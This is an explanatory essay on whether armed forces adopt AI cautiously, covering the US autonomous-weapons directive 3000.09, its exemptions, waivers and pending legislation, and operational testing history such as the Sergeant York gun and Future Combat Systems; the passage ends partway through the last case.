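# Are armed forces cautious adopters of AI? Hierarchy, doctrine and testing in the military record

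## The dispute and its terms

Military adoption of artificial intelligence means armed forces buying, testing and using software for work that otherwise takes human judgment, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, ranking targets or guiding a weapon after its radio link fails. Officials and scholars disagree about how carefully armed forces do this. Some say armed forces adopt AI more safely than other institutions because soldiers work under a chain of command, follow written doctrine and put equipment through formal tests. Others say these safeguards fail under pressure. A third group agrees that armed forces move slowly, but attributes the delay to poor software, clumsy buying rules and a shortage of engineers, not to caution.

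The question is hard to settle because the same fact can support different explanations. A programme that takes twenty years, for example, may reflect caution or disorganisation. Armed forces also keep many test results and accident reports secret. Most of the public record is American, so a claim about "armed forces" is often a claim about the US Department of Defense.

The answer affects whose safeguards should govern military AI. In February 2026 Defense One (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had argued that the Pentagon's own safeguards must overrule those that AI companies build into their products. He feared that a limit set by its maker might stop an AI agent from working in use. His position depends on the Pentagon's safeguards being strong enough, and two policy analysts, Kane and Chaudhry (2026), think they are too weak in *AI and the Risks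 of Tearing Down an Old System*.

### What counts as caution

An armed force adopts a system cautiously when it waits for evidence that the system works, uses it only in conditions where it has tested it, and corrects or withdraws it when it fails. The definition leaves out speed because a force can spend years waiting for money and approval without learning anything about the system.

The F-35 fighter program was slow without being careful. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts 25 years from the aircraft's first conception to its first operational deployment (*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, 2021). Yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight, a decision that Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top acquisition official, later called "acquisition malpractice".

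A software team can do the reverse. Suppose it gives a spare-parts ordering program to one depot, watches for errors for two weeks, fixes what it finds and only then gives the program to other depots. The cycle takes a month and meets every part of the definition. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technologists who advise the Pentagon, had something like this in mind when it wrote in *Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019) that "Faster reduces risk", because early users find trouble early and developers can correct it sooner. The reasoning holds where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. A clerk can cancel a wrong order, but most missiles can't be recalled after launch, so the early evidence about weapons has to come from trials.

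### Three accounts of armed forces

The argument that armed forces are cautious about AI rests mainly on incentives. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons under President Biden. In a 2026 interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he said that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries". He argues that an unsafe weapon is a bad weapon, and that commanders and operators whose lives depend on it are "strongly incentivized to get it right". He expects armed forces to be "relatively conservative institutions" about weapons, so he is not very worried about a rogue American drone swarm. He is less sure about other countries' forces.

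Lauren Kahn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another Washington research centre, attributes the armed forces' advantage to their control over users. A company that sells a chatbot has little say in how its customers use it, whereas an armed force can test the tool, write doctrine for it and drill the people who will work with it. Armed forces also have decades of practice with automated machinery. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of the F/A-18, whose pilots the US Navy instructs to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. She concludes that armed forces "may be uniquely positioned" to govern AI well and "could surpass" the commercial sector. These are claims about what armed forces are able to do, not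 findings that they do it.

Michael appeals to rules. According to Defense One, he said the Pentagon still adheres to the AI ethics principles it adopted during the first Trump administration, which cover development, testing and deployment. The same article reports, however, that the Pentagon questions what "responsible AI" means at all in its newest AI strategy, of January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he has also said the military is developing procedures to allow more or less autonomy depending on the risk.

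The reach of the incentive argument depends on who suffers from a mistake. A ship's crew is in immediate danger if its gun misses an incoming missile, but other people are harmed if the gun hits a friendly or civilian aircraft, and the crew's fear of death may even push them towards firing. The argument also holds only if the institution obeys its own rules. Schneider asked Horowitz what the legal limits are worth if a defence secretary ignores them. Horowitz replied that such a failure would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all and had nothing to do with AI in particular. That is fair as far as it goes, but it means the safeguards depend on leaders who obey the law. Military conservatism may also vary with a state's position. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes militaries as "often conservative" about new capabilities, but adds that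 in the nuclear field much will depend on how confident a state is that it could still retaliate after a first strike.

Scharre accepts that this incentive exists but argues that rivalry can outweigh it. He notes that military specifications often make equipment sturdier than its commercial equivalent, and he thinks that without competition armed forces might manage the risks of AI more or less satisfactorily. He does not believe that an AI arms race, in the strict sense, is under way. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020 at $5 billion, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. But he warns that belief in a race can be enough to persuade officials to cut tests short to field a system before a competitor does, which he calls a "race to the bottom" on safety.

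Scharre reports that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and that accidents of all kinds made up nearly 32 per cent of deaths in the force. These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that commanders will not tolerate failure. Armed forces treat such deaths as a regrettable part of the job. People put at risk by unreliable equipment may therefore accept it if they think the capability is worth having. They may also misjudge the risk, since nobody knows the accident rate of a technology that is still in development.

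Other writers who stress pressure trace it to different sources. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that on a number of occasions the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates". He argues that deterrence discourages attacks but does nothing to prevent accidents, and that the pursuit of superiority adds to the risk because rivals copy new technology and may run it with lower standards. Annett and Giordano, writing from the Pentagon's National Defense University, warn in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) that the drive to accelerate can "reduce institutional tolerance for deep evaluation". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) also blames the suppliers. It accuses AI technologists of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace established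 safety methods with vague new terms so that the armed forces can adopt foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) sooner.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, studied the American custody of nuclear weapons and reached a bleaker conclusion, because the limits that he found need neither a rival nor a war. His abstract *Limits of safety* (1995) lists three:

- Extra safety devices in a complex organisation often create hidden common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several devices that should back each other up.
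- In a tightly coupled system one failure quickly brings on others.
- People inside the organisation have narrow interests of their own, and these get in the way of learning from accidents.

Sagan weighed high-reliability theory, which holds that well-run organisations can operate dangerous technology almost without accidents, against the opposing "normal accident" theory (*BOOK REVIEWS The Limits of Safety*). In a passage from his book, quoted in Milan's blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he judged that the officers had done worse than the public knew and better than anyone had a right to expect. In a later book review, *On the Brink*, he wrote that accidents will happen and that American nuclear policy too often seems to assume otherwise.

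Secrecy makes learning from accidents harder still. The physicist Stanislav Shushkevich argued that before the Chernobyl disaster, managers at one Soviet nuclear station could not learn from faults at another, because the reactors could also make plutonium for weapons and were therefore secret. The blog post *Secrecy and safety in complex technological systems* (2021) takes this argument from the writer Richard Rhodes. This is one man's account at third hand, but the mechanism is clear and applies to any armed force that classifies its accident reports.

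Others think the record shows an inability to adopt AI, rather than prudence or recklessness. *Foundations of Future Defense*, by the National Security Commission on AI, a body that Congress created, concluded that the Pentagon "lags far behind the commercial sector" in integrating technologies such as AI. It recommended shared digital infrastructure, a workforce that understands software, and modern business practices. McQuade and colleagues, writing for the Defense Innovation Board, explained that Pentagon officials spend years writing requirements, then choose a contractor, then wait for the contractor to meet every requirement. By then, users' needs and enemy tactics have often changed. Personnel rules also make it hard to recruit and keep programmers. The Board admitted that a 1987 study had "pretty much said it all". These delays are unlikely to be a deliberate safety measure, since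 officials have deplored them for more than thirty years. *Software Acquisition* (2023), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Pentagon had at least partly implemented all 17 recommendations of the Board and a sister panel.

These accounts overlap, and several people hold more than one. Scharre wrote in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that the real obstacles to adoption are "sclerotic bureaucracies", slow acquisition and resistant military cultures, not ethical scruples. Michael vouches for the Pentagon's safeguards but, according to Annett and Giordano, also complains that it has historically under-deployed AI. Danzig discusses the matter too in *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview that Schneider introduces by referring to the Pentagon's "rigid, siloed structure". Hierarchy can encourage haste as well as caution. NSCAI, for example, wanted senior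 officials to drive reform from the top so that the Pentagon would be ready for AI by 2025.

Slow adoption is less reassuring when it results from incapacity. A shortage of engineers delays the purchase of a system, but it also leaves nobody to check the system once there is an order to hurry. Kane and Chaudhry make roughly this complaint about 2026, arguing that officials can waive a rule quickly but that doing so does not make up for a lack of testers.

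### From design to use

All three camps are arguing about the same set of procedures. In the United States, a new weapon first goes through developmental testing, in which engineers and government testers check whether it meets its specification under controlled conditions. In operational testing, ordinary troops then use it in realistic conditions before full production or use. Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, requires both, as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*. Lawyers examine whether troops can use the weapon within the law of war, and a weapon that fails this review should go no further. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that some autonomous weapons must also pass two additional reviews by senior officials. Crews then train with the weapon and learn its limits. Rules of engagement tell them when, where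 and against whom they may use force, often more strictly than the law requires. For a planned strike, joint targeting doctrine also requires positive identification of the target, an estimate of the harm to civilians, and legal review before the commander approves.

Software also needs an authority to operate before it may run on a military network. Kane and Chaudhry estimate that a single authorisation takes twelve to eighteen months and point out that it covers only security. A program can be authorised without anyone having measured whether it recognises a tank. They would speed up the authorisation and keep accuracy testing separate and strict, an example of how a force could become both faster and more careful.

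Testing supplies the evidence that the definition of cautious adoption requires, while training and rules of engagement keep the crew to the tested conditions. None of these steps by itself takes a faulty system out of service. That depends on troops reporting failures and a superior acting on the reports, and Sagan's point about narrow interests applies here. Officials can also grant waivers, which are formal decisions to skip a required step, and Scharre observes that a programme can move slowly through one stage and take shortcuts in the next.

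### Automated, autonomous and decision-support systems

An automated system follows fixed rules, while an autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. One weapon can be both, because the first term describes how the machine works and the second describes who picks the target. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has had on its ships since 1980, normally fires under an operator's direct control. If more missiles come in than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode, in which the gun chooses targets by a fixed algorithm. According to Schneider's interview with Horowitz, about 40 armed forces have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, and many of these weapons are rule-based like the Phalanx. Semi-autonomous weapons, which include most of today's precision-guided munitions, engage targets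 that a person has selected.

Machine learning changes the first answer but not the second. A missile might carry a program trained on thousands of images to recognise enemy tanks, and search for one after launch. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that in older air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot a given input produces a given output, and engineers can trace the cause of an accident. Trained systems offer no such assurance, and nobody can reliably predict how they will behave in conditions unlike those of their training. This makes it harder to meet the requirement to stay within tested conditions, because testers may not know which differences between the test range and the battlefield affect the machine's performance. Scharre reports that in 2019 analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does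 much work for the Pentagon, found the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close" to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications.

Decision-support systems recommend targets or actions to a person, who decides whether to act on them. The Maven Smart System, for instance, gathers intelligence on a dashboard for senior commanders and can suggest courses of action. If software labels a vehicle a tank, troops can in principle check the label, and engineers can retrain the software if it is wrong. *From Reliability to Fit* argues that language models that analyse intelligence or help to plan operations pose a harder problem. A plan has no label to check, and a commander may never learn what would have happened under another one.

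The main danger with such tools is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn thinks that putting a person in front of the screen gives a false sense of security about this, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that review stops working as a check when recommendations arrive faster than people can evaluate them. Horowitz is confident about drone swarms but worries most about this kind of system. He told Schneider that the procedures, training and personal danger that discipline troops operating a weapon do not necessarily apply to the senior leaders who read the dashboard.

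## The US directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons. It is an internal order, not a law, and it sets out how Pentagon staff must design, test, approve and use such weapons. It covers only weapons, so it probably excludes most decision-support software. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued the original in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that it aimed to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", in which a weapon hits people or things that its operators did not mean to attack. The 2012 text listed causes including human error, bad code, jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations.

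The directive allows autonomous weapons that meet its conditions. News reports have often described it as a ban on such weapons, or as a rule that a person must control every shot. Kelley Sayler corrects both claims in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Horowitz, whose Pentagon office oversaw the 2023 revision, made a similar point in January 2023, telling reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

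The Pentagon revised the directive because it has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense under President Biden, approved the revision on 25 January 2023. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding the AI ethics principles of 2020, a flowchart for officials and a working group to advise them. The definition of an autonomous weapon now uses "operator" instead of "human operator", which matters little because the glossary defines an operator as a person. Garamone (2023) wrote in the Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core was unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants much tighter limits, also saw no radical change and called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security concerns.

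### Who picks the target

Whether a weapon needs special approval depends mostly on who chooses its targets. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select individual targets or "specific target groups", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A homing missile that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only what the crew chose. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, unarmed vehicles or cyber tools.

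Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Sayler quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Judgment is also broader than control. It covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so a commander may exercise it without seeing the target.

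This vagueness is sensible in one respect, because a gun with a few seconds to stop a missile and a drone that searches for an hour can hardly share one rule. But a reviewer has nothing to measure, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree about the same weapon. The directive also has a requirement that is easier to check. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for new instructions.

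### Tests, exemptions and signatures

The testing rules apply to every weapon the directive covers, however the Pentagon buys it. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and must look for unexpected behaviour. If the weapon contains AI, they must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly with new data. When engineers change the software after initial operational testing, testers must check that the safety features still work. The armed service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or operating environment that call for more tests.

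On paper, the directive comes close to cautious adoption because it demands evidence, tested conditions and correction, but it sets no numerical standards. Testing must give "sufficient confidence", and in the glossary, minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's aims. The directive assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

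A senior review comes on top of the tests for some weapons. Four classes are exempt from it:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect staffed installations or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft from sudden or massed attack, and that fire only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that fire at materiel to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations;
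- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

The revision widened this list to include the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that this exemption could apply very broadly, because a drone in enemy territory can treat almost any shot as self-defence. He added that targets such as enemy tanks usually have people inside. The revision also exempts a defensive weapon that sits away from the base it protects and connects to it over a network. Breaking Defense took this to mean that the weapon may still fire after the network fails and its distant supervisor can no longer see what is happening. That reading is debatable, because the exemption covers only weapons that an operator can stop.

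Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and the usual purchasing approvals, and officials should record why the exemption applies. These checks are also under pressure to move faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order on counter-drone weapons that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, signed on 28 September 2026. Under the order, lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Ten days may be plenty for reviewing a familiar gun with a complete file, but it is short for a weapon that relies on newly trained software. Many counter-drone weapons are probably exempt, so no senior review would catch what a hurried lawyer missed.

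For a weapon outside these classes, three officials must all approve before formal development, the stage that follows early research and design. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the American forces. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. Laboratory work and field experiments need neither approval, but putting a prototype into operational use counts as fielding and requires the second.

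### Two invented weapons

Suppose the Air Force wants a gun that protects an air base from drones. When a swarm attacks, the gun chooses which drones to shoot while an operator watches and can stop it. Suppose also that the Army wants a small winged munition with no radio link to its crew. It flies to a square area 20 kilometres across, searches for up to an hour for one model of enemy rocket launcher, and dives at the first one it finds. The following questions from the directive apply to both weapons.

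| Question | Base-defence gun | Searching munition |
|---|---|---|
| Does the directive cover it? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it choose its own targets once activated? | Yes | Yes, because a model of launcher is not a specific target group |
| Can an operator watch it and stop it? | Yes | No |
| Does it fire only at materiel, in defence of a staffed base or another exempt object? | Yes | No, it goes looking for launchers |
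| Does it need the senior review? | No | Yes, before formal development and again before fielding |

The gun goes through the ordinary process. Its exemption covers only this use, so if the base commander later wanted the gun to pick out and shoot intruders at the fence, the Air Force would first need the senior approvals.

For the munition, the three officials must first verify that the design keeps it within its set area and time limit, that it accounts for the danger to people and vehicles other than launchers, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they must verify that tests covered realistic conditions, crews have suitable training, a monitoring scheme is in place, engineers have shown that they can correct the software quickly, and the legal review is complete. If the Army later sent the munition to cities instead of deserts, or added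 radar trucks to its targets, the change would be substantial and the officials would have to repeat both of their reviews.

If the same munition had a radio link and the crew used a screen to choose each launcher it attacked, it would be semi-autonomous and need no senior review, provided that it had no mode in which it was meant to choose for itself. Its airframe, warhead and recognition software could stay the same. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A change of settings or orders could therefore make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous. Commanders are not allowed to make that change without approval, but the rule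 depends on their obeying it in combat.

The same article shows that the line is blurred. In its example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered to hide. If the drones hunt them down one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a person selected. The article calls for an update to settle such cases. It also calls for a decision on where AI agents that plan attacks belong, since the directive covers single weapons and planning software is used earlier in the process. The case for clearer definitions is strong because a weapon's label determines whether anyone senior reviews it at all. The working group can advise on a doubtful case, but only if the armed service or agency asks.

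### A review with no public record

The Pentagon has published almost nothing about how the senior review works in practice. In 2019, more than six years after Carter's original directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that it had not yet "required" any weapon to go through the review. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said that at a briefing on 30 January 2023, after the revision, officials would not comment on specific weapons when campaigners asked about past reviews.

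The review's narrow scope explains much of the 2019 statement. The 2012 text already exempted the automatic modes of the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air-defence systems. The most advanced autonomous projects, such as the Air Force's drone wingmen and the Navy's uncrewed ship Sea Hunter, were still experiments in 2023. On this reading, the review was working as its drafters intended but had nothing to examine.

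The directive's deterrent effect is harder to judge, because weapons that nobody proposed leave no record. Project managers may have avoided designs that would involve three senior officials. If so, confusion about the process may have deterred them as much as fear of refusal. Scharre told Breaking Defense that under the old directive it was not clear "who do I talk to, how do I instigate this process". He and Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision made approval easier to seek. If the old directive discouraged weapons only because nobody understood it, it would have prevented some risky designs without anyone weighing their risks.

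Waivers could also explain the statement, as Breaking Defense noted, since a weapon with a waiver was not "required" to undergo review. The outlet did not identify any waivers. Secrecy is another possibility, because a spokesperson would be unlikely to announce the review of a classified weapon. For the years to 2019, narrow scope seems the most likely explanation, because it fits the wording and does not assume a hidden programme.

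In June 2026, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If so, there may still be few weapons subject to the review, although the statement does not cover weapons in development. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* calls the Pentagon "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. No public example exists of the reviewers rejecting a weapon or sending one back for more work, so the strength of the review remains untested as far as outsiders can tell.

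Compliance with other Pentagon guidance on AI offers some indirect evidence. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which has less force than a directive. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the memo. Yet four officials said that their projects' requirements did not match its principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage. Still, the senior review requires a monitoring scheme before fielding, and the officials' answers suggest that some teams have not planned that far ahead.

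### Waivers and notice to Congress

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the three under secretaries involved, or the vice chairman, may request a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need or set an end date for a waiver. A waiver covers the senior approvals and the checks attached to them, but not the testing and legal review that separate sections require for every weapon.

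Congress has tried to make such decisions visible to its members. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. Two earlier acts require the secretary to report any change to the directive within 30 days, and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These laws create a paper trail that did not exist in 2019. But a notice can arrive a month after the decision, and it gives the committees no power to veto the waiver. The Pentagon could also narrow the review so that fewer weapons needed a waiver. The committees would then be told of the change to the directive but receive no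 notices about the individual weapons it exempted.

### The order to rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued memorandum NSPM-11, published as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The update must fit a policy of faster adoption that includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The policy also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable. The memorandum does not mention the senior review or its waiver, so much depends on which barriers the drafters consider unnecessary. Yearly reviews could help the rules keep up with a technology that changes much faster than every ten years, but they also give officials a yearly opportunity to loosen the rules.

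A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected to the pace in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update could lead to civilian deaths and to fratricide, meaning mistaken attacks on American or allied troops. He also argued that enemies might tamper with hastily fielded weapons to cause such an incident, so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. This partly answers the objection that commanders care less about harm to outsiders, because such harm could lose the armed forces access they need. He asked six questions, including whether allies had received briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory, and requested answers by 26 June.

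The update was due on 3 September, but no revised directive had been made public by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the text without releasing it. According to Bloomberg News, it had already changed its targeting doctrine that April, without announcing it, to allow for fully autonomous systems in future. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Hegseth ordered work towards an Autonomous Warfare Command at the end of September, even though no revised directive had been published.

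The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (2026), would put much of the directive into law, so the Pentagon could not rewrite it alone. The bill sorts weapons and AI tools into two levels of risk but requires a review for both levels, before prototyping or formal development and again before fielding. Unlike the directive, it would cover AI tools that are not weapons. Each approval would expire after three years. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It has no general waiver for urgent need, only one for an updated legal review.

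In other respects the bill is looser than the directive. It would set a policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable. The exemption for defence against sudden attack would no longer cover only staffed bases and crewed vehicles. A weapon without constant human monitoring could also be exempt if the secretary, after a review, judged it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defence committee objected within 30 days. The bill would also replace the three vetoes with the signature of the under secretary for research and engineering, who would have to consult the vice chairman only before fielding. Emil Michael, who holds that post, has complained that the Pentagon uses too little AI. The firmer legal footing doesn't seem worth giving the decisive say to the official with most reason to hurry.

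Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the bill into its draft of the annual defence act in June. The draft would also create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would provide some of the learning that Sagan found lacking in nuclear custody. It relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check the weapons, although the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon.

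Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on the final act in late November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its prospects uncertain. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the Senate committee from January 2027. The proposal may therefore return even if this year's act passes without it.

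## Operational testing and claims of technical readiness

Officials who review an autonomous weapon depend on evidence from testers. Each American armed service has its own agency to test its weapons. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian, approves the plans for the most important trials and reports to the defense secretary and Congress on how the weapons performed.

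### What the test office can stop

Congress created the Director's office in 1983 because lawmakers did not trust the services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and a new anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, had embarrassed the Army in tests. Lawmakers had also complained that the services were not giving them the information they needed (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). The Senate approved the office by 91 votes to 5, according to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). In 1986 Congress added live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle to learn whether its crew would survive. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, traces that change to unrealistic tests of the Army's Bradley Fighting Vehicle.

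The U.S. Code section *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* gives the Director some independence from the services. The President appoints a civilian to the post without regard to party and must give Congress the reasons for any dismissal. The services must share their test records and admit the Director's observers. The Director reports to Congress every January.

These powers let the Director stop a weapon's testing but not its purchase or use. A service may not begin operational testing of a major weapon until the Director approves the plan. The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* also forbids the Pentagon to go beyond low-rate production, the limited first batches, until initial operational testing is complete. People who worked on the weapon for its manufacturer may not run that testing, and computer simulation alone does not count towards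 it. After the tests, however, officials may buy a weapon that the Director considers ineffective. They may also send it to troops before the tests end, in which case the law requires only that the Director report on it. Low-rate production can also be large. Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 F-35s before the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

Much of the Director's influence therefore comes from publicity. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, calls the office "the hammer" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025). He says journalists and members of Congress read the office's annual report, so a service knows a bad result will bring questions. He doubts that the Air Force's own test centre has the standing to get a fault fixed.

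### The Sergeant York gun

The Army wanted the Sergeant York gun to travel with its tanks and shoot down helicopters and low-flying aircraft. To save time and money, Ford Aerospace built it largely from existing equipment, including 40-millimetre guns, an old tank chassis and a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter. The radar had trouble telling a hovering helicopter from the trees behind it. The Army nevertheless began buying the gun before ordinary soldiers had tried it in realistic conditions.

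Soldiers tested the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun in mock battles against aircraft in 1985. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation concluded that the gun was better than the older Vulcan but did not protect friendly forces adequately and broke down too often. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August, after the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion.

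Testing worked in this case, because realistic trials exposed a faulty weapon and the Pentagon withdrew it before it reached operational units. But the Army would have learned the same thing for much less money if it had held the mock battles before ordering the guns. The withdrawal also depended on Weinberger, since no law required him to act on the report. Another secretary could have accepted the Army's argument that an improvement on the Vulcan was worth having.

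### Technology readiness levels

The Sergeant York's builders had good reason to trust many of its parts, but nobody had shown that the parts worked together. Officials face the same difficulty years before operational testing, when they decide whether a weapon is ready for formal development. They have no finished weapon to test, so they rely on technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA devised in the 1970s and the Pentagon later adopted. At level 1 scientists have observed a basic principle, and at level 9 the technology has worked in real operations.

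The disputes are mostly about levels 6 and 7. Level 6 means engineers have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, which can be a good imitation of the battlefield. Level 7 means the prototype has worked in an operational environment, such as an aircraft in flight. Congress in effect chose level 6 in a law of January 2006. It required a senior official to certify that a major programme's technology had reached that level before development began, unless the official granted a waiver. GAO has recommended level 7 since 1999.

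Suppose engineers are building software that recognises tanks from a drone. They might reach level 6 by flying a prototype over a test range with parked tanks in clear weather. For level 7 they would have to fly it on the intended drone where troops would use it, with vibration, dust and crews unfamiliar with the software. Problems with combining parts tend to appear at this point, and they are cheaper to fix before a contractor has designed the whole aircraft around the software.

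Programme offices tend to claim a higher level of technical readiness than their programmes have reached. They usually supply the first rating themselves, and the term "relevant environment" is open to interpretation. Their staff have often spent years persuading others that the armed forces need the weapon. The offices also compete for money. If one admits that its radar is at level 4 and a rival claims level 6, the rival looks like the better investment. GAO has argued for years that this competition rewards offices for making promises they cannot keep.

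Honest officials can make the same mistake because of optimism bias, the tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar projects have gone. Stricter honesty rules would not help. A more promising remedy is to have outsiders rate readiness and to compare the schedule with what happened on earlier programmes. The chain of command can make correction harder, because an engineer who thinks a rating is too high may have to tell a superior who has already announced it.

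### Future Combat Systems

The Army began formal development of Future Combat Systems in May 2003, when by GAO's count about three-quarters of the programme's critical technologies were immature. The Army wanted light armoured vehicles, robots, drones and sensors that shared one network. The early plan called for vehicles of about 20 tons, light enough for transport aircraft to carry, compared with around 70 tons for an Abrams tank. Crews would make up for thin armour by using the network to see the enemy first, so their safety depended on software that had not yet been written.

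Pentagon policy already recommended more mature technology at this stage, but the law did not yet require level 6, and senior officials approved the start of development anyway. In 2004 the Army postponed equipping its first units by about four years. In 2008, nearly five years into development, GAO reported that only two of the 44 critical technologies had reached level 7. By GAO's standard, all of them should have reached it before development started. The estimated software had grown from about 34 million lines of code to about 95 million.

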